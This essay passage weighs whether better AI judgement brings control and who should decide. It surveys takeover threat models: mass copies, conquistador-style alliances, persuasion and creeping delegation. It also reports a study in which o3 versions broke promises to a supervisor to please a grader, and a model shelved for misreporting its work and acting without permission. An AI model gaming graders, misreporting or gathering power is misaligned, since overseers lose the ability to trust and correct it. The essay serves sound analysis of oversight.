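Premise 4 is that better decisions yield control over events. In the terms of the maximiser's formula, let A be the set of actions open to an agent. The best result it can expect is:

max EV(a), over all actions a in A.

Better judgement helps an agent find the best action in A, the set of actions available to it, while power adds actions to that set. Suppose a machine can respond to a flood only by warning the town, and a perfectly timed warning reduces the expected damage from £10 million to £8 million. An engineer who controls the dam upstream can reduce it to £4 million even if she opens the gates later than she should, so she has more control over the outcome despite her worse judgement. Premise 4 holds only if a machine with good enough judgement could use the few actions it starts with to gain access to things like the dam.

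### Gorillas and chessboards

In *Human Compatible*, Russell gives the best-known reason to think that better decisions could bring control over events. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise to the human line. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people do with their forests. Russell's "gorilla problem" is whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contains much more intelligent machines.

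The example shows that strength doesn't protect a species from a cleverer one, even one that means it no harm. People mostly clear the forests where gorillas live for timber and farmland. But gorillas had no say in how humans developed, whereas people can test machines, restrict what they have access to, or decide not to build them, at least for as long as the machines depend on people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that loss of control is the default result of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Their online supplement *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* divides the work of intelligence into prediction, which is anticipating what will happen, and steering, which is choosing actions that lead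 to a particular result. The chess program Stockfish steers so well that it checkmates a human opponent whatever they try, short of turning the program off.

A system may be excellent at steering with the actions it has and still have very few of them, so premise 4 is not true by definition even if intelligence includes steering. In a chess game, Stockfish has every legal move available from the start, and its opponent has to play by the same rules. Outside the game, people can turn the program off, refuse to carry out its moves, or never connect it to the board.

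Yudkowsky and Soares point out that good prediction often requires some steering, since a physicist may have to design an experiment and find stronger magnets halfway through. Reason's review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, replies that a weather model able to run experiments would forecast better than one that couldn't, but still wouldn't control the weather. Both points seem right. It may be hard to build a very good predictor that never acts, but acting to learn about something is very different from controlling it.

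### Many copies at a human level

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on Cold Takes, that control may not require superintelligence. Training an AI model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so whoever trains the first human-level model could use the same computers to run a great many copies.

If training a model takes 10³⁰ operations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about 3 × 10²¹ a year, the computing power used for training could then run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky estimates several hundred million copies for a model built around 2036, which is more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money and rent more computers.

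Karnofsky asks only whether the copies could defeat humanity, leaving aside why they would want to. He asks readers to imagine hundreds of millions of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. Most of us would find that alarming, even though none of them could touch anything on Earth.

Karnofsky agrees that people could make things harder for the AIs by switching off the computers. He thinks a large population of AIs would still find a way round this, for example by persuading or paying people to rent computers for them. He also doubts that rival companies' AIs would keep one another in check, since having many companies build them wouldn't help if the AIs sided with each other against people.

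The outcome then depends on whether the AIs would side with each other. The journalist Timothy Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, expects AI to lead to a competitive economy not very different from today's, with no single dominant system. In such an economy, a group of AIs trying to get rich would find that other AIs had already taken the easy profits. Copies of one model might coordinate better than strangers do, because they reason alike. But reasoning alike would also give them the same weaknesses, so people who learned to catch one copy misbehaving could probably catch the rest.

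### What the conquistadors had

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo explains why he thinks a group can take over a region without starting out stronger than everyone else in it. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with around 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with fewer than 200 soldiers. Between 1507 and 1515 Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized several of the most important ports around the Indian Ocean.

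These men had steel, horses, guns or better ships, but Kokotajlo doubts that equipment was enough. He thinks that if Cortés had given all his weapons to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home, they would not have conquered Mexico. Kokotajlo gives much of the credit to strategy and diplomacy, which the invaders had learned from earlier conquests. Pizarro, for instance, followed a plan much like Cortés's. A machine that had read all of history would have some of that experience, though only second-hand.

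The usual objection is that smallpox and other European diseases were the main reason the Spanish conquests in the Americas succeeded. Kokotajlo replies that disease didn't help Afonso, and that even an empire that had lost 90% of its people would have vastly outnumbered the Spanish. His reply underestimates what such losses do to a society. An army that loses nine-tenths of its officers may be unable to fight, however many soldiers are left.

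Famous conquests are also a biased sample. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into the interior of Florida. They had the same kind of equipment and experience as other Spanish expeditions, but only four survived to reach Mexico. A weaker society also does not always stay weaker. Japan was far behind in military technology when American warships arrived in the 1850s, but it adopted Western methods quickly enough to remain independent.

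About 98% of Cortés's army were local allies, many of whom had their own reasons for fighting the Aztecs. His example is therefore good evidence that a newcomer with few resources can get others to supply them, but little evidence that a newcomer can succeed without them. A machine might find allies most easily in a society as divided as Mexico was, where each side feared its old enemies more than it feared the newcomer.

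### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor base their case against premise 4 on the need for resources and cooperation. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, in a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), proposes replacing the "slippery" idea of intelligence with capability and power. The essay also includes a diagram of the steps from better AI to loss of control. As Kalish explains it in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, people who worry about superintelligence treat more capable AI as more powerful AI, or at least expect greater capability to lead inevitably to greater power. Narayanan and Kapoor think laws, institutions and incentives determine how much power a capable system gets.

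In a later guide in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they add that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone can see the harm done by the delay in modernising it. A brilliant design for a new system would not by itself provide the money, agreements or retrained staff needed to introduce it. In the podcast *Beyond Superintelligence* (Singh and Kapoor, 2025), Kapoor similarly argues that even very capable systems need people and institutions to make choices before they have power in the real world. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) also criticises writers who imagine that advanced AI will simply dissolve human institutions.

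The obvious reply is that people will make those choices in the machine's favour because it is useful. Suppose a shopkeeper lets an AI system order her stock, but checks each order before it goes out. After a year of changing almost none, she stops checking. After five years, the system has negotiated all the contracts and nobody in the shop knows the suppliers. She can still switch it off, but she would risk empty shelves. The system's decisions now determine what she sells, even though it never seized control of the shop and may not want it.

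Competition would encourage many people to delegate decisions to AI. If one shop saves money by letting an AI system order goods without approval, its rivals will be tempted to follow. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* describes Narayanan's view that AI will take most decisions out of the hands of chief executives such as Apple's Tim Cook. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can delegate a great deal and stay in charge, much as the owners of a company stay in charge of its managers.

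Powerful people today are kept in check partly because they need others to work for them. Fisher's *Liberty by Design* gives the example of an army. Most soldiers would refuse an order to fire on civilians, which limits what a commander can do, but a commander with an automated army wouldn't need their cooperation. Automation could remove this check in companies and governments too. Power would then go first to whoever gives the machines their orders, and to the machines only if they stopped obeying. This weakens the argument that AI will always need human cooperation, because how much it needs depends on how much work people have already handed over to machines.

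### Cats, emus and people

In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk published on his website Idle Words, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski asked how Stephen Hawking would get a cat into a carrier. Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, could have studied cats for years and still had no way to make an unwilling one get in. Cegłowski chose him because an AI on a server, having no body, would also have to talk others into doing what it wanted. Einstein could have picked the cat up, but he would have been using his strength rather than his intelligence.

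Cegłowski's third example involves whole groups. In 1932 Australian soldiers with machine guns set out to kill emus that were damaging crops. The birds scattered, and the army gave up.

MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) answers that an AI with an internet connection could hire someone to put the cat in the carrier, as anyone else would. People are also easier to influence than cats, because an AI can bargain with them, reason with them or threaten them in words. The cleverer side also tends to improve with each encounter. People, for example, once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control.

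The emus' victory didn't last either. A bounty on dead birds worked much better than the army had, and hunters claimed about 57,000 bounties in six months of 1934. Similarly, an owner may fail to get her cat into a carrier one morning, but people decide where most pet cats live, what they eat and whether they can breed. The machine would not have to win every encounter with people to have that kind of control over them.

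However, controlling cats takes breeders, vets, pet-food makers and millions of owners rather than one clever person, and between them these people had hands, money and tools from the beginning. Hiring someone to catch the cat also requires a person willing to take the job. The reply to Cegłowski therefore refutes the idea that a machine needs a body, but the machine would still need people to cooperate.

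Barak and Edelman doubt that a machine could easily get that cooperation by talking, because greater intelligence helps little even when an adult tries to talk a child out of a toy. Lee argues in Understanding AI that people are most easily persuaded by those they trust, preferably face to face, whereas an AI starts without friends or a face. He adds that if a stranger started asking a company's employees oddly specific questions, the company would probably notice and tell them not to answer. One of his readers pointed out that large organisations are still not very good at resisting fraudulent emails.

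Experiments suggest that text alone can be more persuasive than Lee allows. In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues published a study in which 900 people debated topics online with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic information about its opponent, such as age and political views, it was more persuasive than a person in 64% of the cases where the two weren't equally persuasive. Without that information, it was about as persuasive as a person. But people lose nothing by changing their opinion in a short debate. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests, which is much harder and which the experiment didn't test.

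### Why the cleverest people are not in charge

If intelligence led reliably to power, we might expect the cleverest people to run things. The Swedish army test scores that Barak and Edelman use show that they mostly don't. The figures are averages for men in each occupation:

| Occupation | Score (standard deviations above average) | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
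| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Political scientists | 0.9 | 513 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

The political scientists scored higher than the politicians, and the economists scored higher than the people who run companies. Barak and Edelman doubt that companies are overlooking cleverer candidates, because companies pay their leaders so much that they have a strong reason to choose well.

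The same table also contains evidence for the other side. All of these groups score above average, and among chief executives the scores rise with the size of the company. If scores vary as much among members of parliament as among everyone else, a man who scores two standard deviations above average is about four times as likely to enter parliament as an average man (e^(0.7 × 2) ≈ 4). For doctors, the same calculation gives about 11 times. High scorers may also prefer medicine to politics. The cleverest person Cegłowski has known, a former roommate, spent his days playing World of Warcraft. MIRI replies that companies have commercial reasons to build AI systems that get things done rather than ones that only play games.

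A more general reply is that human abilities span a narrow range. Nobody can reach an apple five metres up, so a study of people would find that height makes no difference to who gets it, but a giraffe could reach it easily. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplements, adds that some human groups have dominated others through fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning, with almost no difference in their brains. The giraffe example shows that an ability with a weak effect within the human range could have a strong one beyond it. Whether it does is a separate question, because some advantages stop mattering past a certain point, just as a giraffe twice as tall as the tree gets no more apples than one that just reaches the top.

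In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) questions whether individual intelligence explains human power. She compares a genius in the Stone Age with an average American today. The genius may struggle to fetch a pot of water, while the American can order drinks from across the world because other people made discoveries and passed them on. On this view, humans have more power than gorillas mainly because they share and store what they learn, so a machine cleverer than any one person would not necessarily match humanity's power.

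This is a serious problem for a simple version of the gorilla argument, but the machine in the thought experiment would start with all the knowledge that people have stored. Copies of it could also share a new discovery almost instantly, as MIRI points out. The rest of the American's advantage consists of ships, factories, shops and people who will deliver a drink for money. The machine would know how all of these work, but it wouldn't have them.

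Grace also thinks the usual argument for AI takeover would wrongly imply that corporations take over the world. A large company can do things that no individual could, and it pursues profit, which is not quite what other people want. Yet companies haven't taken control of the world, though some have a great deal of influence. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a company relies on human brains, and adding staff doesn't make it steadily cleverer, since employees have to spend more and more time keeping each other informed. A company also depends on workers who can resign, and one made up of AI systems might not.

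### Two firms

Most of these arguments compare a machine with people who have no AI. Barak and Edelman think this is the wrong comparison, because people will have AI too. They imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and in the other AI does everything. If the first firm can compete successfully with the second, a very capable AI with its own plans could not outmanoeuvre people who had good AI tools.

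In the first firm, an adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The chief executive can understand the reason and check later whether the share has grown. In the second firm, the AI might follow a strategy as hard to explain as a queen sacrifice in chess, which can be fully justified only by an enormous tree of possible replies. Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such strategies work outside games, since the world soon becomes too unpredictable for them. They also note that checking an idea is usually easier than finding it. Undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics, for example, though it took some of the best minds in history to discover it.

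The AI firm might win without any brilliant strategy, though, simply because it doesn't have to wait for a person. Let p be the share of the AI's decisions that are wrong, c the share of those mistakes that the chief executive catches, L the loss from each mistake, and d the cost of waiting for her to look at one decision. If she never spoils a good decision, her review is worth having when:

p × c × L > d

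Suppose a manager reviews an AI's decisions. The AI is wrong 2% of the time, she catches half its mistakes, and each mistake would cost the firm £20,000. Her review then saves £200 per decision on average, which is worthwhile if the delay costs £50. If the AI improves until it is wrong only 0.2% of the time, her review saves £20, less than the delay costs. But for a merger that could lose the firm £100 million, her review would still save £100,000 on average. She should leave routine orders to the AI but keep the final decision on the merger.

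A person therefore stays useful longest where a mistake would be very expensive, where there is time to think, and where she knows something the AI doesn't. A firm that asked her only about such decisions would lose little speed, so the human-led firm may be more competitive than the chess example suggests. But hundreds of small decisions that nobody reviewed can commit the firm to a course that nobody chose, as happened to the shopkeeper. And c may fall as the AI's reasoning gets harder to follow, until the chief executive catches nothing and approves whatever she sees. She would then lead the firm in name only. Kokotajlo imagines something similar in politics, where a group of people with AI advisers defeats its rivals and the advisers gradually become the real rulers.

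The comparison also assumes that the advisers are on the chief executive's side. Barak and Edelman expect this because they are considering systems trained on short tasks, each scored separately. Suppose an AI that writes software also writes the tests for its own future work. It could write a faulty test now, accept a low score for it, and get easy high scores later. Barak and Edelman argue that a system trained to do well on each task separately would have no reason to accept the low score. They admit in a footnote that such training might produce long-term goals by accident.

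Their essay dates from 2022, when most AI systems answered one question at a time. By 2026, AI agents were working for days on single projects, such as formalising mathematical proofs, so it is less safe to assume that AI advisers will have only short-term goals. Karnofsky's scenario is most dangerous when the AIs that people turn to for help are working with the others. A chief executive could have advisers from several developers check one another, but this helps only if they don't all share the same fault.

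## Whose goals the machine serves and who should decide

A decision is good or bad only relative to a goal, so a chief executive needs advisers who are on her side as well as clever. Suppose a town can afford one new bus route. A route along the high street would save 1,000 people ten minutes a day each, or 10,000 minutes in total. A route to an outlying estate would save 150 people, who now have the worst journeys in town, 40 minutes a day each, or 6,000 minutes in total. The council should choose the high street if it wants to save as much time as possible, and the estate if it puts the worst-off first. Better predictions alone couldn't settle which goal it should pursue.

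### Reason needs a goal

In *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983), Herbert Simon called reason "a gun for hire" because it can serve any goal, good or bad. It can help people reach a goal but can't tell them which goal to pursue. Reasoning draws conclusions from premises, so a conclusion about what someone should do needs at least one premise about what is worth achieving, and more facts can't replace that premise.

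Reasoning can still change many goals, because people hold most of their goals for the sake of other goals. A nurse may want a promotion so that she can give her children a better life. If a machine showed her that the new job would leave her hardly any time with them, she might stop wanting it. Her final goal, the thing she wants for its own sake, would not change. Similarly, two voters who both want cheaper housing may disagree about rent control only because they expect different results from it, and a better forecaster could help settle their disagreement. It couldn't settle a dispute between someone who wants cheaper homes and someone who would rather preserve the fields where they would be built.

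Bostrom (2012) made a similar claim about machines in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A brilliant machine could therefore have a final goal as odd as counting the grains of sand on an island. Orthogonal means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph, where a point's position along one axis doesn't determine its position along the other.

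Bostrom qualified the thesis in several ways. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so an intelligent machine could still be unreasonable in some deeper sense. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will come on a Tuesday. Parfit considered this irrational, but the man might still be extremely good at planning, such as arranging his dental appointments for Tuesdays. The thesis is also only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It doesn't imply that engineers could easily give a machine the goal they had chosen.

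*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people treat the orthogonality thesis, a claim about what is possible, as a much stronger claim about what is likely, and so overestimate the chance of hostile AI. The criticism is fair. An engineer could design a bridge that collapses under a light load, but that doesn't mean most bridges are unsafe. If the thesis is true, we can't count on a machine being good just because it is intelligent, but we still don't know how likely a bad one is.

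### One word, two meanings?

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the usual argument for danger from AI relies on two different meanings of "intelligence". They reconstruct the argument from two claims:

- The control claim: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it.
- The orthogonality thesis: any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

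The argument that superintelligent AI might wipe out humanity fails if its key word changes meaning from one step to the next. For example, banks lend money and a river has two banks, but it doesn't follow that a river's banks lend money, because "bank" has a different meaning in each premise.

They say the control claim is about general intelligence, the kind people have. Someone with general intelligence can ask whether a task is worth doing. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, may decide that winning isn't important. A machine that could do this might revise its goals, so the orthogonality thesis may not hold for it.

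The orthogonality thesis is more plausible for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. The Go program AlphaGo has a lot of this skill at Go, but no information about anything else. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine capable of those thoughts would never think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

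The mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that the machine could consider that thought but would have no reason to accept it, because its standard for comparing goals is its present goal. Suppose its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it considers protecting ecosystems instead. It will compare the two by how many paperclips each leads to, and will nearly always keep the goal it has. It might switch if a more powerful machine offered it a huge number of paperclips for doing so and threatened to destroy every paperclip if it refused. On this view, thinking about goals is one more use of instrumental intelligence, so both claims can use "intelligence" in the same sense.

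People, however, do sometimes give up goals they held for their own sake. Häggström attributes this to confusion, since we seldom know exactly what our final goals are. He may be right, but then his reply seems to work best for a machine with a single, explicit goal. Nobody writes a final goal into a language model. Its tendencies come from training and may be as mixed and unclear as ours, so it might also revise them, for better or worse.

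Häggström accepts that his reply would fail if three disputed philosophical claims were all true: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and that knowing them would make it act on them. Someone who gave each claim a 60% chance, and treated them as independent, would put the chance of all three at 0.6³, or about 22%. Even if all three were true, the moral truth might not favour us. Bostrom has considered the possibility that morality requires maximising pleasure. A machine that acted on this might turn all available matter, including people, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

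Häggström's reply seems enough to defend the argument as a warning, since a warning requires only that a very capable machine might keep a harmful goal. Müller and Cannon agree that a powerful machine with only instrumental intelligence could cause great damage if people designed or used it badly.

### Knowing a value and acting on it

The machine in the thought experiment would have read everything people have written about right and wrong, and would probably know what people value better than any person does. It could predict which bus route the residents of the estate would call fair, and explain why a Buddhist and a Catholic might disagree about a medical treatment. But it could know all this without sharing people's values. A historian of religion can know the rules of a dozen faiths and follow none of them, and a successful fraudster needs to understand trust very well to exploit it.

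Philosophers disagree about how closely moral knowledge and motivation are connected. Immanuel Kant thought that a more rational being would see more clearly what is right and be more strongly moved to do it. David Hume thought that a belief can't move anyone to act without a desire. Müller and Cannon doubt that we can assume a superintelligent machine would have moral insight without moral motivation. Bostrom's response to this kind of doubt is that his thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view. He argues that even if some beliefs motivate action, a machine might have other desires strong enough to override them, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs.

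Moral writing also contradicts itself. Libraries hold both defences of slavery and arguments against it, so a machine that gave every author equal weight would end up with inconsistent views. It could instead follow the arguments and identify those that rest on false factual claims, which would discredit many defences of slavery. But where authors disagree about what matters most, as the two councils do, the machine would need some further reason to side with one of them.

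Still, all this reading should make it easier to give a machine good goals. An engineer who had to write down everything people care about would leave things out. If the machine already understands in detail what people want, its developers only have to get it to act on that understanding. Experiments are needed to find out whether training does this.

### When capability and intended goals come apart

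Developers train many models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the result, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a high score. A model might learn to do what its developers intend, or it might learn to get high scores from the grader. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them. The team, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. They trained two copies of each version on large numbers of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other learned the reverse.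 The researchers used documents rather than instructions because a capable model might recognise such instructions as a test and act accordingly.

Each copy then got a programming job in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. It could finish the job only by breaking the promise. The table gives the share of attempts in which it did:

| Version of the model | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
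|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version kept its promise far more reliably than the earlier one when it expected the grader to reward honesty, and broke it far more often when it expected the opposite. Its honesty therefore depended heavily on which answers it expected to score well. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a striking example, the model recalled that OpenAI's leaders treat a broken commitment as a failure, but it predicted that the grader would fail an honest answer, and it broke the promise.

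The same pattern appeared in trivial choices of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of tests, later versions increasingly followed the grader's supposed taste. When the researchers set users' preferences against those of OpenAI's leaders, or either against an invented European law, the results changed much less during training. So the later versions hadn't just become more responsive to anything they had read.

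These results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The versions tested had no safety training, so the results can't be used to estimate how often the o3 that people use breaks promises. But they show that training for capability can make a model put its grader's approval ahead of what its developers want.

In another example, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, the month before it was due. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, according to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* in the Wall Street Journal. But it was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI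 confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

The cancelled model shows that a more capable model isn't always better behaved, though one case doesn't establish a trend, and the next model might improve in both respects. It is somewhat reassuring that OpenAI found the problem in testing and acted on it. Højmark and colleagues' results make this less reassuring, because a model that aims to please its grader may do well on those tests.

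### Being right and being in charge

Even if developers solve this problem, and the machine judges better than people by standards that people accept, it may not follow that the machine should be in charge. The philosopher David Estlund rejected this kind of inference for human experts in his 2008 book *Democratic Authority*, where he replies to an expert who claims the right to rule, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

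A dentist may know better than you which tooth should come out, but she may not pull it against your will. Estlund argues that in politics one person may rule another only if there is a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view. Reasonable people disagree about who the moral and political experts are, so expertise alone doesn't pass this test. Estlund still thinks the quality of decisions matters. If it didn't, a council could settle everything fairly by tossing a coin. He defends democracy partly because we can expect it to make better decisions than a coin toss would.

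A machine could overcome part of Estlund's argument. If it had publicly forecast floods better than people for ten years, a reasonable person would find it hard to deny that it was better at forecasting them. But no such record could show that the machine was right to put the worst-off first when choosing a bus route. The case for its expertise is therefore strongest for predictions and much weaker for how to value the results.

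The philosopher Joseph Raz gave a more favourable account of authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued that someone normally has authority over you if following their instructions would help you act on the reasons that already apply to you better than deciding for yourself would. A sailor in fog who wants to reach harbour alive should follow a pilot who knows the rocks. On this view, a machine that reliably judged better could have real authority, at least on some subjects. Raz made an exception for matters where deciding for yourself is more important than deciding correctly, and many people would include choosing a husband or a government.

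The case for deferring is most persuasive when mistakes kill people. Supporters of handing over such decisions point to driverless cars, according to Mills (2026) in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an article on the news site Axios. They say people should drive much less or not at all once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

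Suppose human drivers would kill 1,000 people a year in some country and driverless cars would kill 200. Keeping people at the wheel for another five years would cause 4,000 more deaths. Many of the dead would be passengers, cyclists and children on the pavement, who never chose to take the risk. A driver's preference for making his own mistakes would not justify their deaths.

This argument doesn't extend easily from driving to governing. A driverless car goes where its passenger tells it to. Almost everyone agrees that a crash is bad, anyone can count the crashes, and a country can take the cars off the road if crashes become more frequent. If citizens voted to ban human driving, they would be using their authority rather than losing it. With economic policy, people disagree about the goals as well as how to reach them, and it may take decades to find out whether a decision was a mistake.

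### Checking a better judge

Even people who keep the final say have to decide when to use it. Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians with formulas, gave the classic example of when to overrule a formula. In his example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, because he nearly always goes on this day of the week. An observer knows that the professor has just broken his leg and is in a large plaster cast. The observer should ignore the formula and predict that the professor will stay at home.

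The broken leg is a good reason to overrule the formula because it is a definite fact with an obvious effect, and it is too rare to have been included in the formula. Meehl warned that people find such exceptions too often. A clinician who thinks a patient "seems more determined than most" has a vague impression, and the formula's record may already include patients like that.

A machine with all human knowledge would know that a broken leg is likely to keep someone from going out for the evening. Its forecast could be wrong only if it hadn't heard about the accident, and the best remedy would be to tell it and see whether the forecast changes. But that corrects only a mistaken forecast. A machine with the wrong goal may already know every fact a person could tell it, so the person has to be able to stop it.

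People are often poor at deciding when to overrule a machine. In a study published in 2018, Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li examined 15 companies that used a test to help choose staff for low-skilled service jobs. The more often managers overruled the test's recommendations, the sooner their hires tended to leave. In experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published in 2015, people who had watched a formula make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even when they had also seen it do better than a person.

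People also overrule machines too rarely. In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%. These radiologists could read scans without help, so they had a much better chance of catching a mistake than people would have with a superintelligence.

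Both problems arise because people react to the one case in front of them, when they need to know how often the machine is wrong in cases of that kind. They can estimate this from a long record of results, but a good record is weak evidence about rare disasters. If a machine has made n decisions without a disaster, the disaster rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n (at that rate, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none). After 1,000 decisions without a disaster, the rate could be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 30 disasters a year if the machine makes 10,000 decisions a year.

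The calculation also assumes that the machine will keep behaving as it did during the trial. This would be a poor assumption for Højmark and colleagues' model, because its behaviour changed with its beliefs about what the grader rewarded. A developer can make the assumption more likely to hold by including tests that the machine can't distinguish from ordinary work, though this gets harder as machines get better at noticing tests.

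In some fields people can check an AI system's work directly instead of relying on its track record. A mathematician doesn't need to trust a system that writes a proof in Lean, because a simple program can check each step. People can't check a proposed law this way. They can examine the arguments for it and try it in one region first, but they would still have to decide whether the results were what they wanted.

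### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies publicly disagreed over this question. Mills reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The article also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, who told the New York Times in a February interview that where lives or safety are at stake, people will really want to "turn it over" to AI. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions. A spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control, and that Anthropic trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

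Leaders of rival companies had already spoken against a handover, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have "agency over the future" and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". His colleague Dean Ball told Axios that it is extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, though not all of them welcome it.

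Amodei replied the same day, writing that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, as Castro (2026) reports in the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He argued that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that nobody should trade self-determination for efficiency or security. He compared the question with the old argument for autocracy, which would still be wrong if an autocrat made decisions faster, a point close to Estlund's.

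Amodei distinguished AI governing society, which he opposes, from AI completing a whole task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He considers more independence in such tasks often desirable, and *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (Ya Libnan, 2026) quotes him as saying it "will save a lot of lives". He also named cases where companies might need to slow down or stop, such as letting AI build its own successors without enough human supervision. He accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based" positioning, saying they talk about human control while building much the same products as everyone else.

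Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks on the subject. Those remarks don't clearly contradict the post, since most of them concern particular kinds of work. The hardest to reconcile with it is a passage in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which describes a future economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people. Deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, but Amodei presented this economy as one possibility and suggested that the systems' choices might derive from human values.

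Amodei, Altman and Wang all say they reject rule by AI, and their companies all sell systems that do more and more without supervision. It remains unclear where a task ends and governing begins. Many decisions lie between driving a car to a chosen address, which is plainly a task, and writing a country's tax laws, which is plainly governing. A hospital system that dispatches ambulances is completing a task when it predicts which patients will die without help. But when it ranks a child above two pensioners, it is applying a view about whose life should come first, and somebody has to choose that view.

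People could therefore leave predictions to machines and judge for themselves how much the predicted results matter, as a town could ask for the effects of each bus route and then vote. But thousands of small decisions that nobody would vote on also involve value judgments, like those made by the shopkeeper's ordering system. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears a future in which people no longer understand finance, politics or science. People might then still have the right to vote on everything but understand very little of what they were voting for.

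### Is a better problem-solver superhuman?

The philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to describing these systems as "superhuman". In 2023 she asked Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, how a system with no conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) worries that the word leaves out what matters most about being human. She thinks that once people accept that doing tasks well is all there is to a mind, they will value their own freedom and judgement less.

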